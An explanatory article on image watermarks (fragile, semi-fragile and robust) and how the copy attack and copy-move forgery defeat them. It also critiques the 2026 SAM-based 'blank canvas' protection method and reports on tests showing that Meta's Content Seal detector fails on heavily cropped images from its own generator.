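A watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels, so deleting the manifest doesn't remove it. Watermarks differ in how editing affects them.

A fragile watermark is one that even a slight change to the image will break. One simple design divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and computes a 64-bit code for each block from a secret key and the pixel values, ignoring the lowest bit of each value. It then stores the code in those 64 lowest bits, which changes no pixel by more than one grey level. To check the image, the owner computes the codes again and marks every block whose code doesn't match the stored one. The marked blocks show where the image was changed, which a single hash of the whole file can't do.

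Copy-move forgery can defeat this design if the forger shifts the copied region by a multiple of eight pixels both across and down. Each complete block is then copied along with its code, and the code still matches. Including the block's position in the calculation prevents this, because a code computed for one place fails in another. The calculation should also include an identifier for the image, or a forger could paste in blocks from another image protected with the same key.

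JPEG compression alters the lowest bits almost everywhere, so a fragile watermark is of little use after an image is uploaded to a social network. A semi-fragile watermark uses coarser features, such as which of two DCT coefficients in a block is larger. If the coefficients are 60 and 40, light compression might change them to 58 and 43, which preserves the order. In a pasted region, each pair has about a 50% chance of being in the wrong order, so the detector needs to check several pairs in each area. A watermark that tolerates more compression also misses more small edits, so the designer has to decide how much compression to tolerate.

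A robust watermark is designed to survive as much editing as possible. It usually repeats or spreads a message, such as the owner's name, across the whole picture. If a forger covers a tenth of the picture with a copied region, most of the message remains, so the watermark still identifies the owner but doesn't reveal the copy.

| Protection | After light JPEG compression | After a copied region |
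|---|---|---|
| Signed hash of the file | Fails | Fails, without showing where |
| Fragile watermark with block positions | Fails almost everywhere | Fails at the target region |
| Semi-fragile watermark with block positions | Mostly passes | Fails at the target region |
| Robust watermark | Passes | Usually passes |

### The copy attack

A watermark that proves authenticity is useful only if a forger can't add it to another picture. In 2000, Kutter, Voloshynovskiy and Herrigel described a way to do this, called the copy attack. The attacker estimates the watermark in a protected picture and adds it to an unprotected one, without necessarily knowing the key or the message. Despite its name, the attack is unrelated to copying regions within one image.

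Suppose four pixels of plain wall all had the value 100, and the watermark changed them to 102, 98, 102 and 98. Smoothing brings them back to about 100, and subtracting the smoothed picture from the watermarked one leaves about +2, −2, +2 and −2, which is the watermark. An attacker can add these values to a forged picture. In a real photograph, the difference also contains fine texture and noise, so the estimate is rough, but a detector designed to find damaged watermarks may accept it.

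The attack could also work against a genuine photograph. If someone transferred an image generator's watermark to it, a detector might report that the photograph was AI-generated, and anyone who wanted to dismiss the picture could cite the result as evidence.

In 2003, researchers at the watermarking company Digimarc proposed tying a watermark to the content of its picture, so that the watermark fails if someone moves it to another picture. Copy-move forgery is harder for this defence to catch because most of the picture stays the same. If the watermark depends only on the picture's general appearance, it may still match after someone clones a small patch of grass.

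### The blank canvas method

Song, Luo and Wan (2026), in *Creating Blank Canvas Against AI-enabled Image Forgery*, protect a picture by adding adversarial noise, a technique forgers also use to mislead detectors. Their method uses the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a public model that outlines objects. SAM gives each pixel a score for how likely it is to belong to an object, and these scores normally vary widely across a picture.

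Before publishing the picture, the owner adds noise computed to push all of SAM's scores towards the same constant. The picture should still look normal to people. If someone later edits part of it, the noise there stops working and SAM's scores for that area change. A threshold computed for each picture turns the scores into a mask of the edited area. SAM doesn't need to be trained on forgeries.

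Sharp edges and textures were the hardest parts to hide from SAM, so the researchers concentrated the noise in fine detail and let it change each pixel by up to 16 grey levels. They call the noise invisible, but they report no measurement of picture quality in the main paper. Their limit is also far higher than the single grey level that Gragnaniello and colleagues used against forgery detectors.

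The table compares pixel F1 scores with those of EditGuard, which also protects pictures in advance by hiding information in them, and FakeShield, which examines unprotected pictures. A dash means the researchers reported no score.

| Test images | Blank canvas | EditGuard | FakeShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA (splices and copy-move) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Columbia (splices) | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
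| DSO (splices) | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Stable Diffusion inpainting | 0.972 | 0.966 | – |

The method was excellent on inpainting but only slightly better than FakeShield on the older collections. The pictures in those collections were already forged, and the main paper doesn't explain how the researchers protected the originals first. If they added the protective noise after the forgery, the scores don't measure how well the method works when an owner adds it before an image is altered.

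Song and colleagues report no separate score for copy-move forgeries. They cite COVERAGE, the copy-move collection, but their results table doesn't include it. The CASIA score combines copy-move forgeries with splices, so it doesn't measure performance on copy-move forgeries alone.

Copy-move forgery may be harder for this method than inpainting. An inpainting model replaces the protected pixels with new ones that lack the protective noise, but a copied region keeps its noise, much as a copied block keeps its code in the simple fragile watermark. The noise might stop working in its new position, since the owner computed it for the whole picture, or the copy might remain partly blank to SAM. Testing the method on exact copies moved various distances would show which happens.

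The evidence on compression is also thin. F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.945 after "random" degradation, but the main paper doesn't specify the type or strength of this degradation. JPEG compression removes fine detail first, and the method puts much of its noise there. If enough of the noise disappeared, SAM would segment the original objects again, and the method would mark untouched parts of a genuine photograph as edited.

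The results for unprotected pictures must also contain an error, because their IoU (0.378) is higher than their F1 (0.352), which is impossible for the same masks. The comparison still suggests that the noise helps, but how much is uncertain.

A more serious weakness is the lack of a secret key. SAM and the researchers' code are both public, so a forger could copy a region and then run the protection again on the forged picture. If that worked, the whole forgery would look blank. The paper reports no test against a forger who knows about the method.

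### Watermarks on AI-generated images

Several AI companies add robust watermarks to the images their models generate. These can show that a particular generator made a picture, but they don't reveal a region that someone copied by hand in a photograph, because the camera's pixels have no such watermark and cloning them doesn't add one. A detector for these watermarks would correctly have found nothing in the Beirut smoke photograph, since no generator was involved. If someone cloned a region in an AI-generated image, the watermark would probably survive, but it would show only where the image came from.

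Robust watermarks can also fail at their intended task. In July 2026, Meta launched an image generator, Muse Image, and previewed a tool that detects its watermark, Content Seal. *Meta's AI Detector Can't Detect Images It Generated Itself, Report Finds* (Yildirim, 2026) reports Meta's claim that the watermark would survive if people "cropped, compressed, resized, or screenshotted" the images.

For *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own*, published on 10 July, Reuters journalists Vyas and Davis (2026) tested Meta's detector on 40 images from Muse Image. The detector verified all 40 originals but failed to verify 22 (55%) after the journalists cropped them to between about a third and a half of their original size. Yildirim reverses this figure, giving 55% as the share that the tool identified. With only 40 images, the true failure rate for such crops could be from about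 40% to 70%. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal.

These crops removed at least half of each picture, so the test doesn't show how well the watermark survives lighter cropping. But people often crop pictures this heavily before posting them, and Meta had said on its website that the tool could identify cropped images. Vyas and Davis report no test on genuine photographs, so their article gives no false alarm rate.

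The tool's failure rate determines how much a negative result means. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an even chance that a heavily cropped picture came from Muse Image, and the tool finds no watermark. If the tool misses the watermark in 55% of heavily cropped Muse Image pictures and never raises a false alarm, the chance falls only to 35%. The result makes a Muse Image origin somewhat less likely, but it gives the analyst no other evidence about whether someone cloned part of a real photograph by hand.
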